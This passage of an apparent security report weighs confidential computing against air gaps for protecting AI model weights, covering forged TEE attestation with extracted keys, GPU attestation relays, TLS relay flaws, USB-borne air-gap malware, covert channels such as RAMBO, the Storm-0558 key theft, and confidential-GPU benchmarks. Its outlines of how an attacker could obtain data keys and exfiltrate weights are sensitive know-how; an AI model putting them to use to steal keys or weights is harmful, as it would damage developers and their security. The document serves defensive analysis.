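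In 2025 Intel suggested an optional mode called cryptographic integrity as a partial defence against Battering RAM. The mode lets the processor detect some tampering with encrypted memory. It stops DDRop's attack on another customer's virtual machine, because that machine's records use a different key, but it doesn't stop the forged report, because the attacker's own virtual machine and its records share a key. The forged report is more useful than the other attack to a remote thief, who has no interposer in the developer's servers.

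### Passing Nvidia's attestation without a TEE

An extracted attestation key is worse than one forged report because the attacker can use the key anywhere. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how TDX attestation still relies on SGX. A small Intel program inside an SGX enclave holds the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each platform. This key certifies a second key, which signs the virtual machine's report.

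Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning it had every update Intel required. They could then create their own signing keys and forge any SGX or TDX report on any computer, even one without an interposer or a TEE. A key service that required the latest firmware would still have accepted the reports.

The researchers then examined Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. In tests of dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs in TDX, they found that they could present another computer's GPU attestation as their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

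This attack didn't require breaking the GPU or stealing Nvidia's keys. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware signed a fresh random number, but not which virtual machine the GPU is attached to. Software inside the virtual machine normally supplies that link, and the key service's only evidence that this software is running is the CPU's report. An attacker who has forged the CPU's report can forward the random number to a genuine GPU somewhere else and pass on its answer.

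Someone stealing the weights wouldn't need that GPU for anything else, because the data key goes to the CPU side and they can run the decrypted weights on ordinary hardware.

### A key service that accepts any genuine chip

Suppose a developer's key service releases the data key whenever a report has a valid Intel signature, current firmware and an approved software fingerprint. An attacker extracts a signing key from their own server and uses it to sign a report containing the approved fingerprint, along with the fingerprint of a public key they generated. The report meets the policy, so the HSM unwraps the data key and the service encrypts it with the attacker's public key. The attacker can then decrypt the data key and use it to decrypt the weights, even though the HSM and the encryption worked as designed.

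The attacker also needs a copy of the encrypted weight file and a network path to the key service. If the service accepts requests only from inside the developer's cloud account, the attacker must first gain access to that account. But confidential computing is supposed to protect the weights even from an intruder with that access.

Extracted keys also remove much of the protection against stolen credentials, because the attacker can now produce a valid attestation report on a laptop. Under this policy, confidential computing would add little to encryption at rest beyond requiring the attacker to extract one key from one server.

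The attacker could get the data key without forging anything by running the developer's approved program, unaltered, in a genuine TEE on their own server. The program would pass the check and receive the key, which the attacker would then take from memory with an interposer. The attacker may easily get a copy of the program if the developer has opened it to inspection, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise.

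Chuang and colleagues carried out a very similar attack on Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $57 million. All the computers that validate its transactions share one master key, which they keep in SGX enclaves. The researchers extracted one computer's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing the attestation key. A developer who uses one data key for a model on every server has a similar arrangement, so an attacker who controls a single server can steal the model.

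With a complete air gap, the attacker could forge the same report but could not deliver it, because the key service is on the isolated side.

### An allow-list of the developer's own chips

The obvious remedy is for the key service to accept only processors the developer knows. Processors with TDX or SEV-SNP have unique identifiers, and Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* uses these to build an allow-list. When a server arrives, its owner reads the identifier from evidence the manufacturer has signed and issues a certificate for it. The key service later checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the processor's identifier with the owner's certificate.

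This works even against an attacker with an extracted key. The manufacturer's certificate for that key identifies the chip it came from, so the attacker can write a false report but can't make it appear to come from a different chip. Sakurai's list uses the chip's identifier because attestation keys change with firmware updates. Otherwise, the owner would have to issue new certificates after each update. In tests on a TDX server, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

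An attacker now has to compromise a chip that is on the list. Sakurai's threat model excludes supply-chain tampering and attackers who can physically reach the owner's machines. The supply-chain exclusion matters because someone who handled a server before delivery could extract its key, restore the server to its original condition and send it on. The developer would then add a compromised chip to the list, and the attacker could forge reports from it remotely. Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant platform information when the server arrives, which Intel supports with a factory reset for SGX.

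Software attacks can also threaten a listed chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors without physical access. The researchers first ran their own code on AMD's security processor, then exploited weak access controls on the fuses that store the chip's permanent secrets. AMD's processors derive their signing keys from such a secret and the firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret should be able to sign as if the chip had the newest firmware.

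This weakens one of the better defences against SEV-SNP's flaws, which is to reject reports from old firmware. It also means an intruder with enough control over a listed Milan server might extract its secret and forge its reports from then on. A developer can avoid this particular attack by leaving Milan processors off the list.

The list becomes a target, like the release policy. But a developer adds servers much less often than it starts them, so it can keep the list's signing key offline and require several people to approve each addition.

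### Revocation

A chip must come off the list when the owner sells or scraps the server. Otherwise, anyone who buys the server second-hand has a machine that the key service still trusts, and can take as long as they need to attack that machine.

The owner also needs to revoke a chip after a compromise. Intel and AMD can also revoke keys, but someone has to report the problem and wait for them to act. In Sakurai's design, the owner publishes its own revocation list, which can take effect much sooner.

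Either kind of revocation helps only after someone notices the theft. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home leaves no traces in the developer's logs until they use it, and even then the forged request may look normal. Revocation can't take back a data key that the service has already released. If the key service accepts any genuine chip, revoking one does little good, because the attacker can buy another server and extract its key.

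### Proof of location on rented servers

A developer that rents machines may not know which processors it will get, so the cloud provider has to vouch for them. AMD lets a provider's servers sign their attestation reports with a key that AMD has certified for that provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, much like *TEE Anchor*, let any owner sign a certificate for its own machines, but they work only with Intel processors.

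Rezabek and colleagues use a second chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which many servers already contain. The provider certifies the TPM, and the virtual machine's report and the TPM's report must contain matching measurements. This requirement is meant to stop an attacker from combining a report from their own server with TPM evidence from the provider's server. The prototype runs on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's processors don't yet record the measurements the prototype needs while a virtual machine is running.

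Sakurai objects that a TPM adds its own weaknesses, such as TPM-Fail, an attack that needs no physical access. He also points out that getting a report from a TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The first objection is serious, but the delay hardly matters for a server that has to load more than a terabyte of model weights.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a public registry of chips and their locations. This approach is slower because the alliance adds a machine only after costly checks and a majority vote. The checks can include a visit from a member. The registry suits parties that don't trust one another, but a developer with its own data centre already knows where its servers are and would gain little from it.

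These methods show that an organisation with a reputation to lose accepts responsibility for a machine, but none of them measures where the machine is. The developer then depends on that organisation's guards, technicians and records.

### Diverted and relayed connections

A key service can verify a genuine report from an uncompromised machine and still send the data key to a different machine. Many systems send secrets over attested TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report or uses one instead of the certificate.

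*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that these protocols check what software a server runs but not which server it is. An attacker on the network can therefore divert a connection to any other server that runs the same software in a TEE. This is harmful only if one of those servers is compromised, but a single compromised TEE anywhere in the world could receive secrets meant for the others. The attacker could use their own server with an interposer for this.

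In a relay attack, the attacker requests a report from the genuine server and passes it to the key service. The key service accepts the report as proof that its encrypted connection leads to that server, but the connection ends at the attacker's computer. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a program that checks protocol designs mathematically, to examine seven ways of tying a report to a connection. They found all seven vulnerable.

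The flaw is that the server supplies its report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The final keys don't exist yet, so the report can't be tied to them. If the report contains only the client's random number, the attacker can forward that number to the genuine server. If it also contains the server's temporary public key, the attacker needs the matching private key.

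CVE-2026-33697 is the official record of this relay flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* (2026), the flaw affected both TDX and SEV-SNP, and an attacker first had to extract the temporary private key through physical access, a side channel or a similar leak. No patch was available when the record appeared in March 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the problem also affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

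The remedy is to attest after the handshake, when the final keys exist. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues urge developers to switch to this method. The company Privasys did so in September 2026, but according to the researchers' analysis, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable that month.

How much a relay attack endangers model weights depends on how the key service delivers the data key. If it sends the key through the attested connection with no further protection, an attacker who relays the attestation successfully receives the key. If it first encrypts the data key with a public key named in the attestation report, the attacker can't decrypt it without the matching private key. They might still get that private key if the virtual machine generated it from poor random numbers. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues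 mention a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

The extra encryption doesn't help against diversion, because a compromised server can generate its own key pair and present its own valid report. An allow-list does help, since the attacker's server isn't on it. Sakurai argues that a list would also mitigate relay attacks, but this assumes that private keys leak only through physical attacks. The software attacks on AMD's virtual machines make that assumption hard to accept. A developer needs both the list and a connection that attests after the handshake.

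### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD both say these physical attacks are out of scope. Intel points to a 2021 publication that described the limits of its memory encryption, and it declined to issue official vulnerability records for WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5 servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations.

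Their position is reasonable for the situation they had in mind, in which a reputable company runs the servers in a guarded building and the customer mainly fears hackers. It is much less satisfactory for a customer who wants protection from the company that runs the servers, which is one of the main purposes confidential computing is sold for. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop could be installed by data-centre staff, through tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by a government.

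Guarding the building is necessary but not enough to stop a remote thief, because the thief's server is somewhere else. The key service must also reject every machine outside the building. Intel similarly tells customers to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, and suggests that owners identify their machines during attestation.

The reply is therefore adequate if the key service accepts only listed chips, nobody hostile has handled those chips, and the owner removes each chip from the list before it leaves the building. An attacker with an interposer then has to get physical access to one of the developer's servers through a burglary, an insider or a tampered delivery. An allow-list does not fix the software flaws in the processors or in the program that serves the model.

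A state could combine the two kinds of attack. DDRop needs only one brief visit to a server to plant a device, and afterwards someone who controls the host can run the attack from anywhere. An attacker could plant the same device in an air-gapped server, but would have no connection for using it remotely.

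## How air gaps and key stores have failed

Spies have repeatedly used USB drives to remotely control malware inside air-gapped networks. They have also stolen a powerful key from Microsoft, a major cloud provider. In the best-documented cases, the victims lost documents and emails, which are far smaller than model weights but often larger than the keys that protect the weights.

### Malware that travels by USB drive

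The security company ESET (2021) counted 17 publicly known malware toolkits built to cross air gaps. Four of them became public in the first half of 2020. All 17 were espionage tools, and all used USB drives to move data across the gap.

Most of these toolkits let attackers work entirely remotely. The attackers first infect an internet-connected computer, for example with a malicious email. When an employee plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive, which the employee later plugs into an isolated machine. A few toolkits need an accomplice on site to prepare the drive and collect the results.

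The malware still has to start running on the isolated machine. More than three-quarters of the toolkits used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature to infect machines from a drive. Some attackers exploited flaws in Windows that let the malware start without the user doing anything, while others tricked the user into opening a document or an installer. About half of the toolkits could only send data out, so the attackers couldn't change the malware's instructions once it was inside. The rest could also carry commands in.

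All the toolkits attacked Windows computers. Large AI servers mostly run Linux, so these tools would not work on them unchanged. But a group capable of stealing frontier weights could write a Linux version, or start with a Windows computer that staff use inside the isolated network.

### GoldenJackal's attack on an embassy

In 2024, the security company ESET described how a group called GoldenJackal had attacked air-gapped computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019. ESET could not link the group to a particular country or determine how it first got into the embassy's internet-connected computers. Kaspersky, another security company, had found the group using tampered software and malicious documents elsewhere.

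Once GoldenJackal controlled a connected computer, it waited for someone to insert a USB drive. A worm, which ESET never recovered, copied itself to the drive together with a program ESET named GoldenDealer. The worm probably hid a real folder on the drive and took its name and icon, as a similar worm the group used later did. An employee who clicked on the fake folder at an isolated computer would have installed GoldenDealer there.

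GoldenDealer collected a description of the isolated computer, including its users, running processes and installed programs, and saved it in a hidden directory on the drive. When the drive returned to the connected computer, GoldenDealer sent the description to the attackers' server. The server could reply with more programs, which the drive carried back to the isolated computer. GoldenDealer was already running there and started the new programs itself, so this time nobody had to click on anything.

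The GoldenDealer malware used only drives that regularly crossed the air gap. On a connected computer, it changed one letter O in the drive's startup code to a zero, and on an isolated computer it changed a second O to a zero. It exchanged data only if it found both changes.

To get files out, the attackers used a program called GoldenRobo on the connected computer. It searched every drive for files less than a week old, packed them into an archive and uploaded it. ESET inferred that another program had copied files from the isolated computer to the USB drive, but did not find that program. If it also arrived by USB, the drive had to cross the gap four times before the attackers received their first document.

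GoldenRobo looked for office documents, images and archives, as well as file types that commonly hold digital certificates and private keys. A later GoldenJackal program, which the group used against a government organisation in the European Union, normally ignored files over 20 megabytes, but it took a file of any size if the name contained a word such as "pass", "login" or "key".

ESET gives no total for the data stolen in either campaign. In the second, which lasted from May 2022 to March 2024, the attackers used some computers on the victim's network to collect files, others to pass them along, and others to send them out as email attachments or uploads to Google Drive.

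### A North Korean campaign in 2025

The method is still in use. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to APT37, a North Korean-backed group.

The attack begins when someone opens a malicious shortcut file on a connected computer. Two of the programs it eventually installs handle USB drives. One, VirusTask, hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so anyone who plugs the drive into another computer and tries to open a file infects that computer. The other, ThumbsBD, uses a hidden folder on the drive to carry commands to isolated computers and bring stolen data back. A command can include a victim's identifier, so the attackers can target one isolated computer among several.

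Park analysed the malware but did not name an air-gapped victim or say how much data the group stole, so the campaign is better evidence of what the group prepared to do than of what it achieved. But it shows that a state-backed group still considered USB drives worth new development work four years after ESET's review.

### Why terabytes are harder to carry out

GoldenJackal's tools would have skipped a typical weight file because it is the wrong type and far too large. The group could easily change those settings, but it would still have to move a very large file. Emailing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in 20-megabyte pieces, one per email, would have taken 78,000 emails.

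The USB drive also limits how fast an attacker can take data out. VirusTask infects a drive only if it has at least two gigabytes free. At two gigabytes per trip, an attacker would need 780 trips to remove Kimi K3's weights, or about three years at one trip per working day. An empty 64-gigabyte stick would still need 25 trips, and its owner might notice that it kept filling up.

A two-terabyte portable drive could hold the whole model, and copying the model at a gigabyte per second would take 26 minutes. Having to use removable media to get the model out is therefore not much of an obstacle if staff routinely carry large drives in and out. This could easily happen at an isolated training site, where someone has to bring in terabytes of data and may take the drives away to refill them. The developer can close this route by keeping every drive that enters on site or destroying it there.

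The malware also has to reach the weights. An employee is more likely to plug a USB drive into an office computer on the isolated network than into a server with GPUs. The attackers would then have to find the servers and break into them, and might have to wait for the drive to make another round trip whenever they needed to send new instructions. On a connected network, they could do the same work in minutes.

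The embassy's losses therefore overstate how weak air gaps would be for model weights. They are a better guide to the risk for keys, because a 32-byte data key fits on any drive, barely changes its free space and can be carried out in a single trip.

Attackers can also steal weights without an existing network connection. An employee with access to the servers can copy the weights to a drive and walk out with it. Someone who handles a server before delivery can hide a radio in it, giving the isolated machine a connection that its owner doesn't know about.

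### Signals from isolated computers

Malware on an isolated computer can also send data out through a covert channel, without a removable drive. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has demonstrated many such channels, using sound, light, heat, vibration and radio waves. All of them require malware on the isolated computer, so the attacker still needs an infected USB drive, a tampered update or some other way in.

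In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) used a computer's memory as a radio transmitter. Electrical currents in the memory's wiring give off weak radio waves whenever the computer reads or writes data. In the simplest version, malware on the computer writes to memory continuously for a fixed time to send a 1 and pauses to send a 0. A radio receiver with an ordinary antenna picks up the signal, and a program decodes it.

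Guri tested three desktop computers at different speeds and distances. The table also includes a faster optical channel, in which malware flashes the hard drive's activity light, from *LED-it-GO* (2017) by Guri, Boris Zadov and Yuval Elovici. The last two columns show how long each channel would take to send Kimi K3's weights or a 256-bit key, ignoring errors and interruptions.

| Channel | Bits per second | Distance tested | Kimi K3's weights | 256-bit key |
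|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-drive light | Up to 4,000 | Within sight of the light | 99 years | 0.06 seconds |
| Memory radio, fast | 1,000 | 3 metres, with 2–4% of bits wrong | 395 years | 0.26 seconds |
| Memory radio, medium | 200 | 4.5 metres, with 3–4% of bits wrong | 2,000 years | 1.3 seconds |
| Memory radio, slow | 100 | 7 metres, with no errors | 4,000 years | 2.6 seconds |

No plausible improvement would make these channels fast enough to send the weights. When Guri raised the radio's speed to 5,000 bits per second or more, over 5% of the bits were usually wrong. Even without errors, sending the weights at 5,000 bits per second would take about 79 years.

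At an error rate of 3%, about eight bits of a 256-bit key would arrive wrong, but the malware could send the key several times so that the attacker could correct the errors by comparing the copies. Guri estimates that sending even a 4,096-bit RSA key would take only 4 to 42 seconds.

Someone also has to receive the signal. An antenna within seven metres of the computer usually means somebody has been to the building, although Guri describes the person with the antenna as a remote attacker. A truly remote attacker would have to take over a device already there, such as a security camera that can see the hard-drive light.

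In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) explored one way of doing this with an employee's smartwatch. The attacker infects the watch through a malicious app or message, and separately gets malware onto the isolated computer. The computer's speaker plays tones too high for most people to hear, 18.5 kilohertz for a 0 and 19.5 for a 1. The watch picks them up with its microphone and later forwards the data over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. At the example setting of 50 milliseconds per bit, a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds, plus time for synchronisation and error checks. Reception is less reliable than with a phone on a desk because the wrist moves and the wearer's body absorbs some of the sound.

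Servers seldom have speakers, and a data centre is noisy. In earlier experiments, Guri and his colleagues made sounds without a speaker by using fans, hard drives and power supplies, but conditions in a server room would still be much worse than in an office. Heavy memory use also interferes with the radio channel. The channel kept working when Guri ran the malware inside a virtual machine, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong, but he warned that a large workload elsewhere on the computer could disrupt the signal. A server running a large model would have such a workload much of the time.

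A newer channel has similar practical limits. *SPECTER* (2026) describes malware that sends data to a suitable receiver by controlling the power supply to a USB device. It worked on Windows and Ubuntu Linux computers, but no data got through with some combinations of computer, device and receiver. The user could also notice the device repeatedly cutting out or notifications appearing on the computer.

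Defenders can keep phones, watches and radio equipment several metres away from isolated machines. Guri found that copper shielding one millimetre thick blocked the memory signal effectively, though he considers it too expensive for wide use. Shielding a few rooms would probably cost little compared with a building full of AI chips. In his tests, software that looks for suspicious memory activity raised too many false alarms to be much help.

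A leaked key is of little use to an attacker while the encrypted weights are also behind the air gap. But if a developer isolates only the key service and keeps the encrypted weights in connected storage, an attacker could copy the weights over the internet, get malware into the key service on a USB drive or in an update, and receive the key within a few seconds. An HSM would not necessarily prevent this, because malware that controls the key service could use the HSM to unwrap the data key.

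A small isolated key service is therefore a worse substitute for isolating everything than it first appears, but it is still much easier to shield and guard than a data centre, and it rarely needs new software.

In its 2021 review, ESET found no publicly documented attack that used a covert channel of this kind, though people had claimed to see some. It advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. GoldenJackal and APT37 also used USB drives, so that advice still looks sound for most organisations. A developer has more reason to take covert channels seriously if an attacker can already reach its encrypted weights.

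### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to China and traces the intrusion to a single stolen key.

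Microsoft used this key to sign login tokens. When someone logs in to an online service, an identity system issues a signed token that identifies them. Other parts of the service check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with the signing key can therefore forge a token for any account the key covers, without knowing a password or breaking into a user's computer.

The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. As a result, the key could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, the email service Microsoft sells to companies and governments. It could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft's logins.

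The State Department noticed the forged tokens before Microsoft did because it paid extra for a detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own rule to look for unusual entries. After the department's warning, Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that somebody else was signing tokens with its key.

The Board's review does not explain how the attackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 possibilities, from an insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program crashes. It later found that it had no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024.

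Storm-0558 had also broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through an engineer whose computer it had infected before Microsoft bought his employer. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the key theft but has no direct evidence. It lacked the logs to establish when or how the group took the key, or whether the group took other keys.

### What an HSM and regular replacement would have prevented

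An HSM would have made it much harder to copy the key. A properly configured one signs tokens internally and never puts the key in an ordinary server's memory, so a crash dump from that server could not contain it. An intruder who got into Microsoft's signing system could still have used the HSM to sign false tokens, but only while the intrusion lasted, and Microsoft could have logged the requests.

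Nobody can be sure an HSM would have stopped this theft, because nobody knows how it happened. For instance, if an insider copied the key when Microsoft created it, storing the key in an HSM afterwards would not have helped. The Cyber Safety Review Board claims only that isolated storage reduces the risk, and it accepts that traditional HSMs may be impractical for some very large services.

The case for rotation, or replacing keys regularly, is stronger. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. But it was still rotating consumer keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the process caused a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. The Board concludes that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued rotation, automated it or set up such a warning.

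Key rotation would not have prevented every version of the attack. If the group stole the key in 2021, rotation would have made the key useless by 2023. If the group had access to Microsoft's keys in 2023, it could have taken a newer one. With the monthly rotation that the Board suggests, the group could have used each key for at most a few weeks, whereas it had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

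Rotating keys does less to protect encrypted weights than login tokens. Once Microsoft cancelled the signing key, the forged tokens stopped working, but replacing a data key does nothing about copies of the weights that a thief can already decrypt.

### Logins that protect the weights

Storm-0558's method could also work against a key service for model weights if administrators change its release policy through an ordinary cloud account. An attacker with the cloud's token-signing key could impersonate an administrator and approve a malicious program.

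Requiring several administrators to approve each change protects against the theft of one person's credentials, but not necessarily against the theft of a signing key, which an attacker can use to produce valid logins for all of them. To avoid this, each administrator could sign the change with a separate hardware device, and the key service could check those signatures without relying on the cloud's login system.

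The review also describes how Google detects forged login tokens. Google records as many tokens as possible in a database when it issues them, so it can recognise one it never issued, even if the signature is valid. A developer could similarly record every server it starts and give keys only to those servers.

Attackers have long sought such keys. The Board reports that Google connected Storm-0558 with the group that broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009. That group tried to find out where companies kept the keys for their login systems. Investigators also link Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA, whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. A leading AI developer should expect groups this experienced to target its key service as well as its weights.

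### Intrusions that nobody reports

These cases are public because somebody noticed them, and several discoveries depended on luck or unusual effort. The State Department had bought a log that few, if any, of the other victims had. ESET first saw GoldenJackal's newer tools in 2022 but could not identify their makers. It connected the tools to the group, and traced the embassy attack back to 2019, only after the attackers used a program that resembled one Kaspersky had described.

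Intrusions into air-gapped networks are especially likely to go unnoticed. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their software sends from customers' computers, and isolated computers can't send them. ESET calls this a significant blind spot and notes that several toolkits were active for many years before anyone exposed them. Its count of 17 toolkits is therefore a minimum.

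The count also doesn't show how often air gaps work. An attack may leave no trace if the malware never reaches the isolated network, or gets in but can't get anything out. Organisations that stop an attack on their most secret systems have little reason to announce it. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many air-gapped networks exist and how many of them attackers have tried to enter, and nobody publishes either number.

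The known victims also differ from AI developers. Embassies and government offices have to exchange documents with the outside world, so their staff use USB drives constantly. An isolated cluster of AI servers could have much stricter rules, but it would also hold something that a state might spend far more to steal.

Case reports are an even weaker guide for confidential computing, because attacks through the host and requests with forged attestation may leave little trace. Governments have also relied on air gaps for much longer than AI developers have relied on TEEs to protect weights. Far fewer reported thefts from TEEs than from air-gapped networks would therefore be poor evidence that TEEs are safer.

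## Measured costs of each protection

The main drawback of confidential computing is lower speed, because encrypting the traffic to and from a GPU takes time. An air gap does not slow the GPU, but the developer has to give up the public service and do by hand many things that a network does automatically. Several 2026 benchmarks measure the slowdown from confidential computing, but nobody seems to have published a figure for the lost service and extra work that come with an air gap.

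### Eight GPUs with protection on and off

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing, tested an Intel server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same disks, models and GPUs, once in a confidential virtual machine with GPU protection on and once with both protections off. They restarted the machine between runs because leftovers from earlier programs could distort the results. One early, uncontrolled run showed a 16% performance loss on a workload that actually loses 2%.

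Confidential mode reduced a trained model's output by 1 to 3% when the software was well configured. MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, lost 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard software not adapted to confidential mode, the much smaller Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% on one GPU. Training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer.

To make up for a 3% loss, a developer needs about 3% more GPUs. A 39% loss would take 64% more.

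### The charge on each command

The CPU directs the GPU by sending it commands, such as an instruction to multiply two tables of numbers. In confidential mode, every command passes through an encrypted control channel. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one took 3.45 microseconds with protection off and 15.7 microseconds with it on. The extra 12 microseconds or so are the same for a large task as for a small one, so programs that send many small commands suffer most:

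added time per step = commands per step × about 12 microseconds

In one test, the server program vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, and in each step the model produced one new token for every customer it was serving. The formula predicts that this adds about 2.3 milliseconds per step. The measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and output fell by a third.

The 12 microseconds per command is a minimum. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, protection added 3.7 milliseconds instead of the predicted 2.2. With all eight GPUs in confidential mode, each command took about 31 microseconds.

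Software can avoid most of this overhead by recording a sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it in response to a single command. In the artificial test, this cut the protected step from 6.36 to 2.59 milliseconds, which was only 4% slower than an unprotected step using the same technique.

The 34 to 39% loss had a related cause. After each step, the server copies the new tokens from the GPU back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the copy holds up the server program, so the GPU has to wait. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which reduced the loss on one GPU to under 1% in most tests. The loss was still 6.5% in the worst case, which had long inputs and outputs.

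Engineers have fewer tools for making such improvements in confidential mode, where Nvidia disables detailed GPU timing and profiling to prevent leaks.

### The charge on traffic between GPUs

When a model is spread over several GPUs, the GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, which Blackwell encrypts in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that bandwidth fell by 10 to 18% in this mode and the delay for a small message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Better software can reduce the traffic between GPUs but cannot remove this overhead.

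GPUs exchange the most data while the model processes a prompt, and much less while it generates the answer. Longer answers therefore spread the overhead over more tokens. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens, although single runs like these can be off by about two percentage points.

The loss also depends on how the developer divides the model across GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7, whose attention layers (which relate the tokens to one another) were split across GPUs, lost 9% with 4,000-token inputs and 14.5% with 32,000-token inputs. Qwen3.5-397B, whose attention layers were not split, lost 11.1% with the shorter inputs and 1.9% with the longer ones. The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the models are different, but the measured traffic is consistent with the split causing the difference.

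Training slows down more than well-configured inference because it needs constant exchanges between GPUs. For a model with 41 billion parameters, the time per training step rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. With 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, it rose 24%, from 14.5 to 18 seconds.

### Why other benchmarks found larger losses

Hang Yin and Kevin Wang work for Phala, which also sells confidential computing, but their paper *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports much larger losses. They measured a 13 to 27% drop in output on a B300, a faster Blackwell GPU, when the server was at full capacity. When they limited the rate of incoming requests, the server had time to spare, so the loss was only 1%.

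They agree with Asad and Grunseid that the arithmetic hardly slows down. In their tests, multiplying large matrices ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown came from transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU, which had to wait for one another, while vLLM's default settings assume that they can overlap. Turning off overlapping in vLLM raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 on an unprotected server, so the loss fell from 21% to 9%. Most of the remaining loss came from working without overlap, which would also slow an unprotected server.

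Yin and Wang measured a larger relative loss on a faster GPU. With the same software and workload, the loss was about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300, because the B300 speeds up everything except the encrypted transfers. The loss could be even larger on future GPUs unless the link to the CPU also improves.

An older GPU gave results in between. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of one H100 in Google's cloud for Anonym, which Mozilla owns. Confidential mode reduced speed by 15% and 17.5% for two models. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them as a share of the slower, confidential speed, while the other figures here use normal speed. The first token also took 22 to 28% longer to arrive. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the slowdown because it includes no detailed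 timings.

Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance in confidential mode. In its table of 14 tests on a B300 server, the loss ranges from 1.0 to 7.5% and averages 3.9%. Nvidia used server software patched for this mode, including a patch that moves token copying off the critical path.

| Benchmark | GPUs | Server software | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Adapted | 1–3% in typical use |
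| Nvidia | B300 | Adapted | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Not named | 15–17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Standard | 13–27% at full load |

Nvidia and Phala both used B300s, so the GPU alone can't explain the gap between their results. Software is the most likely main cause, since Asad and Grunseid removed a loss of more than a third by changing the software. The models, number of GPUs and answer lengths also differed, and no experiment separates all these effects.

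Three of the four benchmarks come from companies that sell confidential computing or the hardware for it, which have a reason to present configurations that work well. Phala published large losses, but it presented its own remedies alongside them. Most of its B300 results also come from single runs. The 1 to 3% figure is therefore best read as what specialists can achieve after tuning. The largest model that either Nvidia or Confidential.ai tested had 397 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3.

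### Loading a model and training across servers

Encrypted transfers also slow weight loading. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 63-gigabyte model, with vLLM's default loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. At those rates, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about two hours to load with the default loader and three and a half minutes with the faster method. A developer using the slow loader would have a strong reason to avoid restarts, even when a security update or a change of keys requires one.

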